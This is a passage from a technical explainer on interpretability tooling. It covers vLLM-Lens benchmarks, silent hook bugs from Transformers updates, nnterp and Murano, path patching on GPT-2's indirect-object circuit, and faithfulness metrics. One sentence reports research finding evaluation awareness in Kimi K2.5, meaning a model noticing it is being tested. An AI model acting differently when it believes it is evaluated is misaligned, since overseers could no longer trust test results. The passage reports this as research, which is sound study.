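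The example also suggests why capturing values inside the MLP would take more work. A hook on the first GPU would record only the 5, so a tool would have to collect and join the pieces from every GPU to recover h.

### What the speed comparison measured

The vLLM-Lens developers timed their tool on OPT-30B, a language model with 30 billion parameters. Each tool in the comparison generated 1,000 completions for prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset and saved the residual stream at one layer for every token.

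| Compared with | Result for vLLM-Lens |
|---|---|
| Plain vLLM, saving nothing | About 20% slower |
| Hugging Face Transformers | 8.1 times as fast |
| NNsight 0.6.3 running on vLLM | 10.6 times as fast |
| TransformerLens | 44.8 times as fast |

For the tools that don't set a batch size automatically, the developers started with 512 prompts and halved the number until the run fit in memory.

Most of vLLM-Lens's speed advantage over Hugging Face comes from the vLLM engine. If vLLM-Lens is about 20% slower than plain vLLM and 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face, then plain vLLM must be roughly ten times as fast. However, NNsight took about 1.3 times as long as Hugging Face alone, even though it also ran on vLLM. The developers think this was mostly due to problems that were already being fixed in NNsight, which also forced them to split the job into batches to avoid running out of memory.

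In a provisional test, a development version of NNsight with these fixes matched vLLM-Lens's speed on one GPU and took 1.9 times as long on four. NNsight has since reached version 0.8.4, so the 10.6 figure is no longer a good reason to choose one over the other. At the time of the comparison, NNsight's vLLM version also supported only one release of vLLM and couldn't use *pipeline parallelism*, which places different layers on different GPUs.

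The developers had optimized vLLM-Lens on the same computer cluster they used for the comparison, which they note may have favoured it. They expect its advantage to be larger in realistic audits, which mix requests that need steering, probes or neither, because it can handle all of them in one batch. They didn't test that case.

They did run vLLM-Lens on much larger models. The task was to evaluate three lie-detection probes on 371 samples, using machines with four H100 GPUs each:

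| Model | Parameters | Machines | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 1 | 1:58 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 120 billion | 1 | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 4 | 3:22 |
| GLM 5 | 745 billion | 5 | 5:43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 4 | 4:26 |

These times show that probing a model with a trillion parameters can take minutes. They don't show how the tools compare, because the developers have no times for the alternatives. NNsight's vLLM version ran out of memory on several machines even with small models. Probing large models matters because small ones may lack some behaviours. The developers cite Read and colleagues (2026), who found signs of evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.5 but not in smaller models.

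vLLM-Lens gains this speed by offering few sites. It works only with the residual stream, and a researcher who wants another value has to edit its source code, according to vLLM-Lens' *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference*. For an experiment on individual attention heads, the developers' own advice would point to NNsight or TransformerLens.

### Numerical differences between engines

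Before such plug-ins existed, researchers commonly generated text with vLLM and then ran the same text through Hugging Face's library to read the activations. The activations from this second run may not exactly match those vLLM computed when it generated the text.

Fused kernels add numbers in a different order, which can change the result at low precision. In bfloat16, the numbers just above 256 are 2 apart, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, but adding the two ones together first gives 258. Real kernels usually keep running sums at higher precision, which makes these differences much smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

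There is little public evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how much this affects interpretability. Schmitt-Ulms cites small mismatches between vLLM's and Hugging Face's hidden states as a source of bugs when people train draft models on one and use them with the other, but doesn't measure the mismatches. In the forum thread *Customized Model Generation Verification*, a user with a modified Qwen2 model got quite different text from the two engines. The modification may have caused the difference, so the case is weak evidence about rounding. It does show why people want to compare hidden states layer by layer, which vLLM couldn't do at the time.

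Bugs in the engine are another possible cause. vLLM's guide warns that TorchInductor occasionally generates an incorrect kernel and that code that branches on the number of tokens can silently give wrong results. It also says vLLM's cache of compiled code is not always correct. Someone who has edited a model can set `VLLM_DISABLE_COMPILE_CACHE=1` to rule out outdated compiled code, then use the settings in the earlier table to turn off one part of the engine at a time.

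The float64 test would normally separate rounding from bugs, but FlashAttention doesn't support float64 or even float32. Instead, one can run plain attention in float32 as a reference, then measure how far plain and fused attention in bfloat16 each differ from it. If the two errors are similar, rounding is enough to explain them, but if the fused version's error is much larger, there is probably a bug.

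A comparison of hidden states should use the same token IDs in both engines. If each engine generates its own text, a tiny difference can change one token, which then changes everything after it. The hidden states also have to come from the same point in the model. vLLM saves the last layer's output before the final normalization, but Hugging Face returns Llama's last hidden state after it, so the two differ greatly even when both engines are correct.

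A small difference between engines can change a probe's result when the score is close to the threshold, but not when the score is far above it. Researchers measuring small causal effects should run the baseline and the intervention in the same engine with the same settings. When Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the outputs of three attention heads in GPT-2, the logit difference changed by 0.036. If the baseline had come from one engine and the intervention from another, a difference of 0.01 between the engines would have been more than a quarter of the reported effect.

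## Renamed modules, changed return types and the tests that catch them

To read or change a value inside a model, a researcher specifies its location in the model's code, such as `model.transformer.h[5]` or the output of `down_proj`. For most open models, Hugging Face maintains that code in its Transformers library, which changes often. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5 release notes* count 1,200 commits since the previous minor release and announce that minor releases will come every week instead of every five weeks. By 29 October 2026, the library had reached version 5.22.0, according to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

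An update that removes a name is easier to notice than one that keeps the name but changes what it refers to, because code that uses the removed name immediately stops with an error. For example, version 5 removed `model.language_model`, a shortcut to the language component of vision-language models. Code that used the shortcut fails until somebody changes it to `model.model.language_model` or `model.get_decoder()`.

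### The change in Transformers 4.54

Since Transformers 4.54, the layers of Qwen and Llama models have returned a tensor instead of a tuple. Dumas reports that this change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. The first item of the old tuple was the hidden states, so researchers wrote `output[0]` to get them. On a tensor, `output[0]` raises no error but returns the hidden states of only the first prompt in the batch.

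The table shows the effect for a batch of 4 prompts with 10 tokens each, in a model whose vectors have 4,096 entries.

| Code | When the layer returns a tuple | When it returns a tensor |
|---|---|---|
| `output[0]` | Hidden states of all prompts, 4 × 10 × 4,096 | Hidden states of the first prompt, 10 × 4,096 |
| `output[0][:, -1]` | Last token's vector for each prompt, 4 × 4,096 | Last entry of each token's vector in the first prompt, 10 numbers |
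| `output[0].mean(dim=1)` | Average over tokens, 4 × 4,096 | Average over the entries of each vector, 10 numbers |
| `output[0][:, -1, :]` | Last token's vector for each prompt, 4 × 4,096 | Error: too many indices |
| `output[0][:] = 0` | Sets the stream to zero for all prompts | Sets it to zero for the first prompt only |

The second and fourth rows used to be equivalent, but now only the fourth raises an error. If the code then averages the ten numbers from the second row, it produces one plausible number.

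A faulty intervention can look like a weak result. Suppose a researcher adds a steering vector in place to `output[0]` for a batch of 32 prompts, expecting it to raise a certain logit by 3.2 on each. With the new layers, only the first prompt changes, so the average increase is 0.1. A trial run on a single prompt would not reveal the problem, because the first prompt is the whole batch.

The release notes for Hugging Face's *transformers 4.54.0* list six breaking changes, but the change in the layers' return type isn't among them. The notes do describe a refactor that removed the code for returning attention weights and hidden states from the models' `forward` methods. The refactor probably caused the change, since there is little reason for a layer to return a tuple if it no longer returns attention weights.

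Code that *returns* the old form fails with an error. In *fix(examples): te_llama compatibility with transformers >= 4.57*, sbhavani (2026) describes one of NVIDIA's examples, which replaces Llama's layers with its own faster ones. These still returned a tuple. Transformers used to pass `layer_outputs[0]` to the next layer but now passes `layer_outputs` unchanged, so the example stopped with the error that a tuple has no attribute `contiguous`. sbhavani dates the change to version 4.57 and Dumas dates it to 4.54, so checking whether the output is a tuple is safer than relying on either version number.

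The repair made NVIDIA's layer return a plain tensor. A reviewer asked whether this would break the example on older versions of Transformers, and sbhavani replied that it handled both old and new. Judging from the code, an older version would apply `[0]` to the plain tensor and pass on only the first prompt. The same update added a file that pins Transformers to version 4.57.0, so anyone who installs from it avoids this problem.

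Both forms can occur in one model. According to NNsight's page from November 2026, a GPT-2 block now returns a plain tensor, but the attention module inside it still returns a tuple. So `output[0]` is correct for the attention module but wrong for the block.

### Changes in version 5

Many models encode each token's position by rotating its query and key vectors. Attention modules used to store the function that does this as `rotary_fn`. Hugging Face's *Release v5.6.0* lists the removal of this attribute as a breaking change, and code that used `self.rotary_fn(...)` must now call the function directly. Reading the old attribute raises an error, but assigning to it doesn't. If a researcher monkey-patches the function with `attention.rotary_fn = my_version`, Python creates a new attribute that the model never uses, so the output doesn't change.

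A changed return type can cause an error later than the line that misreads it. In version 5, the modules that calculate the rotations for some models, such as Gemma 2 and ModernBERT, return a dictionary with a cosine and a sine tensor for each type of rotation. If old code contains the line `cos, sin = output` and the dictionary has two entries, Python assigns its two *keys* to these variables, and the program fails only when it uses them in arithmetic.

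Version 5 also dropped head masking, an option for turning off chosen attention heads, and made all models accept extra keyword arguments. An old call that passes `head_mask=mask` may therefore run with every head still on. A researcher can check by passing a mask that turns off all the heads, which should change the output drastically if masking works.

Transformers used to load models in float32 by default, but version 5 uses the format in which the developer saved the weights, often bfloat16. This can lower the precision of every activation. In bfloat16, rounding can erase a change of 0.04 in a logit of about 20. Specifying the number format when loading the model avoids the difference between versions.

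Bug fixes can also change what a value means. Version 5.6.0, for example, fixed mixture-of-experts routers that returned probabilities instead of logits. The two have the same shape. Suppose the router's logits for two experts are 0 and ln 3, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. On an affected older version, code that expects logits would apply softmax a second time and get 0.38 and 0.62. Hugging Face lists this fix among dozens of minor ones, not as a breaking change.

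### Standard names and accessors

One remedy is to put a stable set of names between the experiment and the model's code. Dumas's library, nnterp, does this on top of NNsight by giving every model the same tree of modules:

```
StandardizedTransformer
├── embed_tokens
├── layers
│   ├── self_attn
│   └── mlp
├── ln_final
└── lm_head
```

For GPT-2, nnterp renames `transformer.h` to `layers`, `attn` to `self_attn` and `transformer.ln_f` to `ln_final`. For Llama, it only moves `model.layers` to `layers`. The original names still work. If a model uses names that nnterp doesn't recognize, the user supplies them in a `RenameConfig`, which can also list several names for one module.

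Renaming alone would not have helped with version 4.54, because the layers kept their names. For that, nnterp has *accessors*, which get or set a value in a fixed form:

```python
model.layers[5].output     # tensor or tuple, whichever the layer returns
model.layers_output[5]     # always the tensor
```

When nnterp loads a model, it detects which modules return tuples and unwraps those tuples, as nnterp's *Adding Support for Your Model* explains. This does not protect a researcher who uses nnterp but writes the first line out of habit.

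Dumas lists 26 model classes that work with nnterp, although support for attention patterns was unfinished in four of them. The accessors cover the inputs and outputs of layers, attention modules and MLPs. Accessors for queries, keys, values and the activations inside an MLP were future work when the paper appeared, so researchers still depend on Hugging Face's names for those sites. The accessor for attention patterns relies on the site names of NNsight's `source` feature, which are fragile.

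Aliases, such as those in TransformerBridge, keep old notebooks running after somebody renames a module, but they don't help if the value itself changes.

### Addresses in Murano

Murano, the framework that Bayat Makou and colleagues built on nnterp and NNsight, represents the address as a separate object called a Node. A Node contains a layer and a module name, and can also specify a head, a projection and a token position. For example, `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` means the query of head 3 in layer 5 at the last token.

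Murano needs such addresses because it divides an experiment into steps that pass results to one another. One step might select the attention heads with the largest effects and store a list of their Nodes, and a later step called Ablate could read that list and replace those heads' outputs with zeros or averages. A researcher whose script combines several libraries would have to translate each library's names for the heads into the next one's.

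Each step in a Murano pipeline declares which results it reads and writes, and may declare their types. Before running a step, Murano checks that the step's inputs exist and match any declared types. It also warns if two steps write to the same entry. It doesn't check the type of what a step writes, so a wrong type may go unnoticed until another step reads the result. The checks also don't catch a tensor that has the right type but comes from the wrong layer.

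Murano can store more addresses than its operations can use. PathPatch limits an intervention to the information one component sends to another. It is the only operation that uses the projection field, and it does so only when a head's query, key or value receives that information. Other operations that target a component reject an address with a projection. This is inconvenient but safe, because an operation that ignored a projection such as "Q" could change the whole head while the researcher believed only the query had changed.

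Some parts of an address still depend on the model. Murano recognizes standard names such as `residual` and `mlp_out`, but stores any other module path as the user wrote it. Token positions depend on the tokenizer and on padding. In "The capital of Spain is", position 3 is "Spain" for GPT-2 but "of" for Llama, whose tokenizer normally puts a start marker before the text. If the software pads shorter prompts at the end, position −1 is padding for all but the longest prompt.

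Bayat Makou and colleagues note that their case studies don't measure how much the Nodes help on their own. The argument for the Nodes is based on their design. If Hugging Face renames a module, the maintainers can update the mapping in nnterp once, without changing the addresses in anyone's experiments.

### One name for different designs

A shared name can suggest that two models are more alike than they are. Three well-known families place normalization differently around attention:

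```
Llama     x' = x + Attention(Norm(x))
OLMo 2    x' = x + Norm(Attention(x))
Gemma 2   x' = x + Norm_b(Attention(Norm_a(x)))
```

In nnterp, `attentions_output[5]` is the attention module's output in Llama, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2. Llama adds this output directly to the residual stream, while OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 normalize it first. For example, if attention returns (3, 4), Llama adds (3, 4). RMS normalization divides by about 3.54, so with learned scales of 1, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 add about (0.85, 1.13).

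This affects interventions as well as readings. Doubling attention's output doubles its contribution in Llama but has practically no effect in Gemma 2, because Gemma 2's normalization removes the factor of two. A researcher comparing the two models could wrongly conclude that Gemma 2 is insensitive to attention in that layer. The standard tree in nnterp's *Documentation* has no names for the normalization modules inside a layer, so the shared interface does not show the difference.

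Hugging Face's original names have the same problem. Both Llama and Gemma 2 have a module called `post_attention_layernorm`. In Llama, a pre-hook on this module reads x′, the residual stream between attention and the MLP, while in Gemma 2 the same hook reads attention's output before it is added to the residual stream.

In GPT-J, attention and the MLP both read the residual stream as it enters the layer, so there is no intermediate residual stream state between them. Changing attention's output in layer 5 therefore cannot affect that layer's MLP, although it can in Llama.

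Even two layers of the same model may differ in which tokens they can attend to. Releasebot reports that Flint, a mixture-of-experts model that Transformers added in October 2026, uses full attention in some layers, but in most layers a token can attend only to itself and the previous 512 tokens. If a head in one of these limited layers gives no weight to a name 600 tokens back, that is because of the architecture, not anything the head learned.

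### What nnterp tests when it loads a model

Dumas built four kinds of test into nnterp, and these tests run when a user loads a model. They caught the change in version 4.54 on the day of its release.

A shape test checks that a layer's output has one dimension each for prompts, tokens and vector entries. Applying `output[0]` to a plain tensor removes the prompt dimension, so this sort of test catches the 4.54 change. The residual stream, attention's output and the MLP's output all have the same shape, so the test would still pass if an accessor returned the wrong one.

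According to nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing*, attention weights must have the right shape and sum to 1, and changing them must change the model's output. These checks rule out raw scores and the heads' outputs, but a broken calculation can still produce wrong weights that look correct. For example, the True/False mask passed to eager attention produced wrong weights that still summed to 1. The model may also modify the weights after the site and before it uses them, and nnterp advises users to print the source code around the site to see exactly where it is.

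The test that attention weights sum to 1 can also fail at the correct site. GPT-OSS and Flint use learned *attention sinks*, which are extra scores included in the softmax that belong to no token. If two tokens have scores of 0 and ln 3 and the sink has a score of ln 4, the tokens get weights of 0.125 and 0.375, and the sink gets the remaining 0.5. The tokens' weights sum to only 0.5, so a researcher looking for a site where they sum to 1 would not find one.

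Testing that an intervention changes the output catches a hook on a module that never runs, such as PyTorch's `out_proj`. But it doesn't show that the intervention reached everything it should have. The pre-hook on W2, which changed h for only one of its two uses, would pass. So would an intervention that affects only the first prompt, unless the test checks each prompt separately.

*Layer skips that preserve causality.* To skip a layer, nnterp leaves out its computation and, by default, uses the layer's input as its output. Dumas doesn't define causality here, but presumably a skip should affect later layers and leave earlier ones unchanged. Such a test would catch a replacement output in the wrong form, because the next layer couldn't use it. It could miss an off-by-one error in the layer number, since skipping layer 6 instead of layer 5 also leaves the earlier layers unchanged.

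Some tests need the model's weights in memory, and nnterp skips them if the user sets `allow_dispatch=False`. nnterp applies this setting automatically to models that run remotely on NDIF, so the largest models may get the fewest checks. A user can also turn off the checks on renamed modules with `check_renaming=False`.

If nobody has run the tests for the installed versions of NNsight and Transformers, nnterp warns the user and suggests running them by hand. Users will probably see this warning often now that Transformers has a new release every week. The tests run quickly and take little compute on a toy model, which has the same code but far fewer weights. This can catch a changed return type, but not a problem that depends on the real weights.

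nnterp's documentation suggests that an untested architecture is probably working correctly if it loads successfully. Dumas is more cautious in the paper, describing the tests as "sanity checks rather than formal correctness guarantees" and warning that subtle bugs may remain in how nnterp identifies modules or reads attention. Given what the four tests can miss, the paper's description is the better guide.

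### Tests with known answers

The failures in earlier sections suggest further tests that a researcher can write in a few lines. One is to count how often a hook runs:

```python
calls = []
handle = block.W2.register_forward_hook(
    lambda module, args, output: calls.append(1))
block(torch.tensor([1.0, 2.0]))
handle.remove()
print(len(calls))    # should be 1
```

A hook count of 0 means the model bypassed the module, while a count of 2 means the model calls the module twice or a notebook cell registered the hook twice. When a model generates 20 tokens one at a time, the usual count is 20, because the run on the prompt produces the first token. Researchers should count in the same setup as the real experiment, since a CUDA graph or a compiled model can skip a hook that worked in an ordinary run.

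Another test is an *identity intervention*, which reads a value and writes an exact copy back. The output should not change. If it does, the tool may be reading one value and overwriting a different one, or converting the number format. But the output also stays the same if the write never takes effect, so the researcher needs a second test that changes the value by a large amount.

Passing both tests still doesn't show that the intervention is complete. For that, the researcher can insert a value whose effect is known in advance. In the running example, patching h from the run on (3, 1) into the run on (1, 2) should return 10. The table applies all three tests to four ways of changing h:

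| Method | Copy written back, should be 4 | (5, 2) written, should be 24 | h from the other run, should be 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook on a module that never runs | 4 | **4** | **4** |
| Pre-hook on W2 | 4 | **19** | **9** |
| Reads W1's output, writes to a hook point at h | **0** | 24 | 10 |
| Reads and writes at a hook point at h | 4 | 24 | 10 |

The bold numbers are wrong. In a large model, nobody knows beforehand that the second test should return 24. The researcher sees only that the output changed, so the pre-hook on W2 would pass that test and fail only the last one. Only the identity intervention exposes the mistake in the third row. That method passes the last test because the other run's value contains no negative numbers, so ReLU doesn't alter it.

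The earlier test, which replaces a transformer's whole residual stream with another prompt's, also has a known correct result, the other prompt's output. It's best to run it on a batch of at least two different prompts and compare the output for each, because old code that writes in place to `output[0]` passes with a single prompt on the new Llama layers. With two, the second prompt's output doesn't change, which reveals the mistake.

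## Which claims about a model each representation can check

An intervention can pass every test with a known answer and still not support a researcher's claim, because the claim may concern parts of the model that the tool can't reach. Most claims about a model's internals are of five kinds:

| Kind of claim | Example | The least a tool must expose |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Layer 9 contains the right person's name | A way to read the site |
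| Effect | Changing that value changes the answer | A way to replace the value for everything that uses it |
| Path | One head affects the answer by changing where a later head attends | A way to replace the value for one consumer and hold other routes fixed |
| Completeness | Nothing outside these 26 heads matters | A full list of sites, and a way to replace every one outside the circuit |
| Deployment | The finding holds for the model people use | A way to repeat the test in the software that serves the model |

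A *circuit* here means a set of components, and the connections between them, that supposedly produces some behaviour.

A probe can only support the claim that information is present in a model's representations. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) stress in *Causal Abstraction* that a successful probe does not guarantee that the model uses the information. The pyvene experiment on gender illustrated this.

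### Why a variable needs sites that can be set

Effect claims are often about something more abstract than an activation, such as "the network checks whether the first two shapes match". Geiger and colleagues use a theory called *causal abstraction* to define when such a claim is true. It compares the network with a simple algorithm that has named variables. An *alignment* assigns each variable its own set of activations, along with a rule for translating their values into the variable's value. Some activations may belong to no variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if this holds for every intervention the alignment covers:

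```
translate(network after intervention) = algorithm after translate(intervention)
```

One example algorithm takes four shapes and returns True if both pairs match or neither does. It computes Y1 (whether the first two shapes match) and Y2 (whether the last two match), then checks whether Y1 and Y2 are equal. For triangle, triangle, triangle, square, Y1 is True and Y2 is False, so the algorithm returns False. For square, triangle, triangle, triangle, Y1 is False. Copying that value of Y1 into the first case makes both variables False, which changes the answer to True.

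Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand in which four neurons hold Y1 and four others hold Y2. Copying the Y1 neurons' activations between the same two inputs also changes the network's answer to True. Three shapes in four places give 81 inputs, so there are 81³ = 531,441 ways to choose an input to run, an input to supply Y1 and an input to supply Y2. The network matches the algorithm on all of them. For trained networks, researchers usually report the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

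A tool that can only read the neurons can check only the case with no intervention. A network could compute Y1, store it in those four neurons and never use it, and the readings would be the same as if it did. The tool also has to set all four neurons together. If it copies only two, the translation rule may assign no value to the resulting mixture, and the output is then not evidence about Y1. The half-patched h in the running example has the same problem, because h takes one value for W2 and another for the sum.

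### Path patching

For a path claim, changing h for only one consumer is the right experiment. *Path patching* inserts an activation from another run into some of the routes that lead from it and leaves the others alone. With h from the run on (3, 1) inserted into the run on (1, 2), the running example gives:

| Who receives the new h | Block returns | Change |
|---|---|---|
| W2 only | 9 | +5 |
| The sum only | 5 | +1 |
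| Both | 10 | +6 |

The first two changes add up to the third because the block ends in an addition. In a transformer, later nonlinear steps usually prevent changes from adding up in this way.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the idea to any set of paths in any computation graph. Their method gives each consumer its own copy of every shared value, all the way back to the input. The running example becomes:

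```
W2(relu(W1(x_a))) + sum(relu(W1(x_b)))
```

Each copy of the input now belongs to one path. If x_a is (3, 1) and x_b is (1, 2), the result is 9. To test a claim, a researcher feeds the original prompt to the paths that supposedly matter and a different prompt to all the others, then measures how much the output changes. This is difficult because the number of paths doubles with every step that adds to the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 24 such steps, so it has about 17 million paths even if each attention layer counts as one unit.

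Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, had introduced path patching in a cheaper form, which tests one *sender* head and one *receiver* at a time:

1. Run the original prompt and a corrupted prompt, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original prompt again. Replace the sender's output with the one from the corrupted prompt, and freeze every other head's output at its original value. Record what reaches the receiver.
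3. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver the recorded value, and let everything after it run normally. The change in the output measures the path.

The receiver can be the final residual stream or a later head's query, key or value. The query, key and value are treated as separate receivers because a head computes all three from the same residual stream, and changes to them can cancel out. Suppose a head gives attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to two names whose values would add 4 and 0 to a logit, so the head adds 3. The head adds only 1 if a patch to the query reverses the weights, or if a patch to the values swaps the 4 and the 0. But if one patch does both, the head adds 3 again, and the sender appears to have no effect.

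The sites also have to be separate for each head, because all the heads in a layer read the same stream. HookedTransformer has such sites, but on the original GPT-2 a researcher would have to cut the right piece out of the joined vector.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues used path patching to study a task they called indirect object identification. It uses the kind of sentence described in the first section, in which John gives someone a drink and the model should name Mary. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

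They started at the logits and worked backwards. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, and S stands for the subject, John.

| Receiver | Heads that affect it | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | Name movers: 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the right name and copy it |
| Queries of the name movers | S-inhibition heads: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from John |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | Duplicate-token and induction heads | Signal that John appeared before, and where |
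| Keys of the induction heads | Previous-token heads: 2.2, 4.11 | Record which token came before |

Queries, values and keys each served as the receiver at some stage. A tool that could patch only a head's whole input would have mixed their effects. The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, including two *negative name movers*, 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the correct name's logit.

Bayat Makou and colleagues used Murano to repeat parts of the study in 2026. They patched every head's path to the logits at the last token. As in the original study, the three name movers had the strongest negative effects and the two negative name movers had the strongest positive effects.

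The result for the S-inhibition heads held for only two of the three name movers. Patching the path from the S-inhibition heads to the queries of 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference by 28.9% and 22.8% of the gap between the original and corrupted prompts. Patching the path to the queries of 9.6 raised it by 4.9%. Patching the path to the values made no measurable difference. The original study patched the name movers' queries together, so an exception like 9.6 may not have been visible in the combined result.

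Murano's ablation of the three name movers, described in the first section, seems to contradict the path results. These heads had the strongest direct effects, yet ablating them barely changed the logit difference, which went from 3.484 to 3.520. Wang and colleagues had earlier seen a similar result when they removed all the name movers. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads changed their behaviour and took over the copying. They called eight of these heads *backup name movers*.

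Backup heads probably explain Murano's result too. Path patching freezes the other heads, so the backups can't respond, whereas they can respond in an ordinary ablation. Path patching therefore supports the claim that the name movers carry the name to the output in a normal run, and ablation supports the claim that the model can work without them.

An AI system that "rediscovers" this circuit may only be recalling it from its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads when asked, though it wrongly credits the work to Anthropic instead of Wang and colleagues, who were at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley.

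### What unfrozen MLPs leave open

Murano's test of all the heads froze the attention heads but not the MLPs, so a change in a name mover's output could reach the logits directly or through a later MLP.

Suppose a head writes 2 to the residual stream, a later MLP reads it and writes 4, and the logit is their sum, 6. On the corrupted prompt, the head writes 0, so the MLP does too. Patching in the head's corrupted output lowers the logit to 0 if the MLP recomputes its output, but only to 4 if the MLP is frozen at 4. The head's direct path accounts for 2 of the 6, and the path through the MLP accounts for the other 4.

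Wang and colleagues also recomputed the MLPs and counted routes through them as part of a head's direct effect. Both sweeps therefore support the claim that a name mover affects the logits without going through later attention heads, but they can't show that the head writes the name directly into the output. Murano's `freeze_mlps=True` setting removes the route through the MLPs, and it requires only a way to set each MLP's output, which most tools have.

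The MLPs may well matter here. Wang and colleagues found that removing a single MLP usually did little harm, but the model couldn't do the task when they removed every MLP after the first layer.

### Completeness and causal scrubbing

Wang and colleagues checked that the 26 heads were enough by replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Researchers call this share *faithfulness*. A high score doesn't rule out missing parts. If a model has two separate mechanisms and either one can produce the answer, a circuit with just one of them gets a perfect score.

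Wang and colleagues therefore added a harder test, in which they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the results. In the example with two mechanisms, removing the known one disables the circuit while the full model still works. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads produced no large differences. But when the team searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, which shows that the circuit is incomplete.

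These tests also covered just the attention heads. The MLPs and normalization layers kept running, so even a perfect result would have meant only that no other heads matter. A completeness claim always depends on which sites were tested.

*Causal scrubbing*, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a fuller hypothesis: which connections matter and what each one carries. Geiger and colleagues give the algorithm. In the example with shapes, the original input is triangle, triangle, triangle, square, so the first pair matches and the second doesn't. A researcher would:

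1. Replace the Y1 neurons' activations with those from a random input whose first pair also matches, such as square, square, pentagon, triangle.
2. Replace the Y2 neurons' activations with those from another random input whose second pair doesn't match.
3. Fill every connection that supposedly doesn't matter with values from unrelated inputs.
4. Apply the same rules to whatever feeds the replaced values, back to the input.

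If the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer False, although nearly everything inside it now comes from other inputs.

This method needs an explicit computation graph, because the software must have a record of which operations feed which and give each connection its own value. Module hooks can't do this for the running example, because the sum has no module and therefore no input that a hook could set separately. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching as a simpler special case of the method. It leaves the important paths unchanged and needs only two inputs at a time.

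Passing the test is good evidence that the circuit is sufficient. But Geiger and colleagues point out that causal scrubbing uses the algorithm only to choose replacement inputs. It never changes Y1 to a different value to see whether the network's output changes accordingly, which requires the swaps described earlier.

### Faithfulness scores that depend on the ablation

The score of 87% for the indirect-object circuit depends heavily on how the researchers removed the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any such test:

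- the size of the units, such as heads or neurons
- whether to cut whole nodes, single edges or complete paths
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. They then scored the indirect-object circuit again under different ones:

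| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Cut edges instead of whole nodes | Much higher |
| Insert values from another prompt instead of averages | Lower, though clearly so only for nodes |
| Ablate at every token position, not just those the circuit leaves out | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

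The last change is only in how the percentage is averaged. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. The circuit's average logit difference is 80% of the model's, but averaging the percentages for each prompt, 50% and 200%, gives 125%.

Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of edges at particular positions but tested it by replacing nodes. Under the test that best matches their description, the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the whole model's did. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so an average near 100% can hide large errors in both directions.

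Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Replacing a head's output with zeros removes everything the head contributes, including any signal that the next word should be a name. Replacing it with an average over similar sentences keeps that signal and removes only the information about which name it should be. A circuit found with averages therefore explains how the model selects between Mary and John, given that it will output a name. This difference in task may be why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model and task. If the right name must score higher than every other word to count as correct, accuracy also depends on whether the model outputs a name at all.

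Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found the same dependence in individual heads. They gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which it completed with a number 88.1% of the time. Feeding noise to head 5.6 lowered this to 82.5%, while patching in the head's output from a prompt with a different number left it at 88.0%. The head may help the model recognize that a number is present, but not which number it is.

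Miller and colleagues recommend testing edges when a circuit is specified as edges, and reporting the exact procedure for every circuit. They also released AutoCircuit, a library that makes edge patching fast on TransformerLens models. Later tools have made the choices easier to state. Murano, for instance, lets a user pick zeros, averages or values from another run as replacements. But Bayat Makou and colleagues used one fixed set of prompts and corruptions in their reproduction with Murano, and did not test how much their results depend on those.

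### Attribution graphs and the replacement model

Attention heads and MLPs are large units that may do several jobs at once. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents a library that builds circuits from smaller units called *features*. A feature is a direction in activation space that ideally stands for one concept, such as Texas.

The features come from *transcoders*, separately trained networks that stand in for the MLPs. A basic transcoder takes an MLP's input h and predicts its output:

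```
z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)
predicted output = W_dec z + b_dec
```

The vector z holds the feature activations. It is often at least 32 times as long as h, but training makes most of its entries zero on any given input.

For one prompt, circuit-tracer then freezes the attention patterns and the scaling in the normalization layers. This makes everything between one feature and the next linear, so the library can calculate each feature's direct contribution to every later feature exactly, without running a separate ablation for each. The resulting *attribution graph* connects the prompt's tokens, through the features, to the most likely next tokens. The graph also includes *error nodes*, which add the part of each MLP's output that its transcoder fails to reproduce. If an MLP outputs 10 and its transcoder predicts 8, the error node contributes the other 2, but the graph doesn't show where that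 2 came from.

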